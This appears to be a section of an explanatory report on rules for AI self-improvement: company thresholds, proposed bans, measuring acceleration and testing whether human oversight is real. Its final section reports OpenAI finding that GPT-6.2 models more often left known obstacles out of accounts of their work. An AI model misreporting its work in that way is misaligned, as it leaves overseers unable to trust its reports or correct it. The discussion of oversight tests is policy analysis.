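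OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported in July 2026 that no model in the GPT-5.6 family reached High for self-improvement. Four months later, its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, making it the first model OpenAI had released with that rating. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High. OpenAI released both models despite rating them Critical for cybersecurity, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, so a Critical rating for self-improvement might not stop a release either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI for admitting the High rating but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most".

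A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the speed test for Critical comes too late. OpenAI might wait seven months before counting a fivefold speedup as sustained, and by then AI would have made about three years of progress at the old pace. The post also criticizes OpenAI for not defining "generational improvement" and for not having outside evaluators check its self-improvement rating for GPT-5.5. It proposes instead that development halt when an independent body finds that AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months.

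OpenAI could reply that it doesn't have to wait for the speed test, because a model that could do the work of a superhuman research scientist would get the rating anyway. But OpenAI would also decide whether a model met that description. The complaint about outside evaluators is harder to answer.

Google DeepMind also distinguishes AI that speeds up AI development from AI that could replace the people doing it. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, one level applies when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another when AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

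### Pauses and bans

Anthropic argued in a June 2026 report that the world should keep open the option of slowing or pausing frontier development (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*). But Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's October filing, that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A company with that plan would need very good evidence that its rivals had stopped before it would stop too.

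Inspectors could presumably detect a large training run, since it can occupy a data centre for months. They would find it much harder to tell whether a person or an AI system had chosen the next experiment. A pause on all large training runs would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on self-improvement alone, though it would also stop human-machine teams.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, Reason magazine reported in November. The ban on superintelligence would apply whether a company used self-improving AI or people working with AI tools to build it. The bill has not become law, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it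 before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

Casar has also called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, though it is so far only a proposal. Its scope would depend on how it defines self-improvement, since a loose definition would cover what every leading company already does and the strict one might not apply to any of them.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, comes closest to proposing a rule about developing AI without people. On November 30, 2026, he called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The call has no legal force. Britain plans to seek an international agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham has indicated that this should come before a British AI law.

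### One company under every rule

In a hypothetical company, five managers choose the research goals, and AI systems plan, run and interpret the experiments. The company's models are improving 2.5 times as fast as they used to, mainly because of AI, and the pace is still rising. The table shows what would happen if every rule covered this company.

| Rule | Would it apply? | Status in early December 2026 |
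|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's speed condition | Yes | Voluntary company policy |
| Anthropic's replacement condition | Only if AI could choose the goals as well | Voluntary company policy |
| OpenAI's High rating | Almost certainly | Company framework |
| OpenAI's Critical rating | Not because of speed, but perhaps if the AI counted as a superhuman research scientist | Company framework |
| Google DeepMind's speed level | Probably | Company framework |
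| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Depends on what the AI systems are like | Bill, not law |
| Casar's narrower ban | Depends on the definition | Proposal |
| Burnham's call for human control | The company would comply if the managers really had control | Proposal for an international agreement |

Now suppose the managers leave and the pace stays the same. The company is now doing recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, but its position under the speed rules hasn't changed. It would clearly be violating Burnham's principle, and Anthropic's policy would require it to report on the models involved. If AI could already have done the managers' job, the replacement condition might have applied for months before they left.

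### Can anyone measure the speed?

METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, so the same benchmark scores could put the company well below or well above its threshold. Benchmarks also can show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic has told investors that in the past it did not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

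Anthropic's policy partly deals with the delay by letting the company act on its forecasts, but outsiders then have to trust those forecasts. The November announcement didn't specify which future models it was based on or how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic wouldn't let it publish.

If Anthropic leaves important information out of a risk report that covers a model past the threshold, it must show the full text, except anything it has to withhold for legal reasons, to at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer then publishes an opinion, including on whether the redactions were justified.

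How precise a threshold needs to be also depends on what a company must do after crossing it. If the company only has to keep better logs and do more security research, acting a few months too early does little harm. If it has to halt development, it will have a strong reason to argue that the true figure is just below the threshold.

### Can anyone tell whether people are in control?

A rule that people must stay involved avoids the problem of measuring speed, but a company could satisfy it while keeping little control. A manager who approves 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The manager also relies on what the AI systems report, and OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. Anthropic warns investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more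 of its research.

A regulator could test whether managers' control is real by slipping a hundred deliberately bad proposals in among the real ones and counting how many the managers reject. If they reject only five, their approval means very little. A company might train its managers to pass the test, but managers who learned to spot bad proposals would exercise more of the control that the rule is meant to protect.
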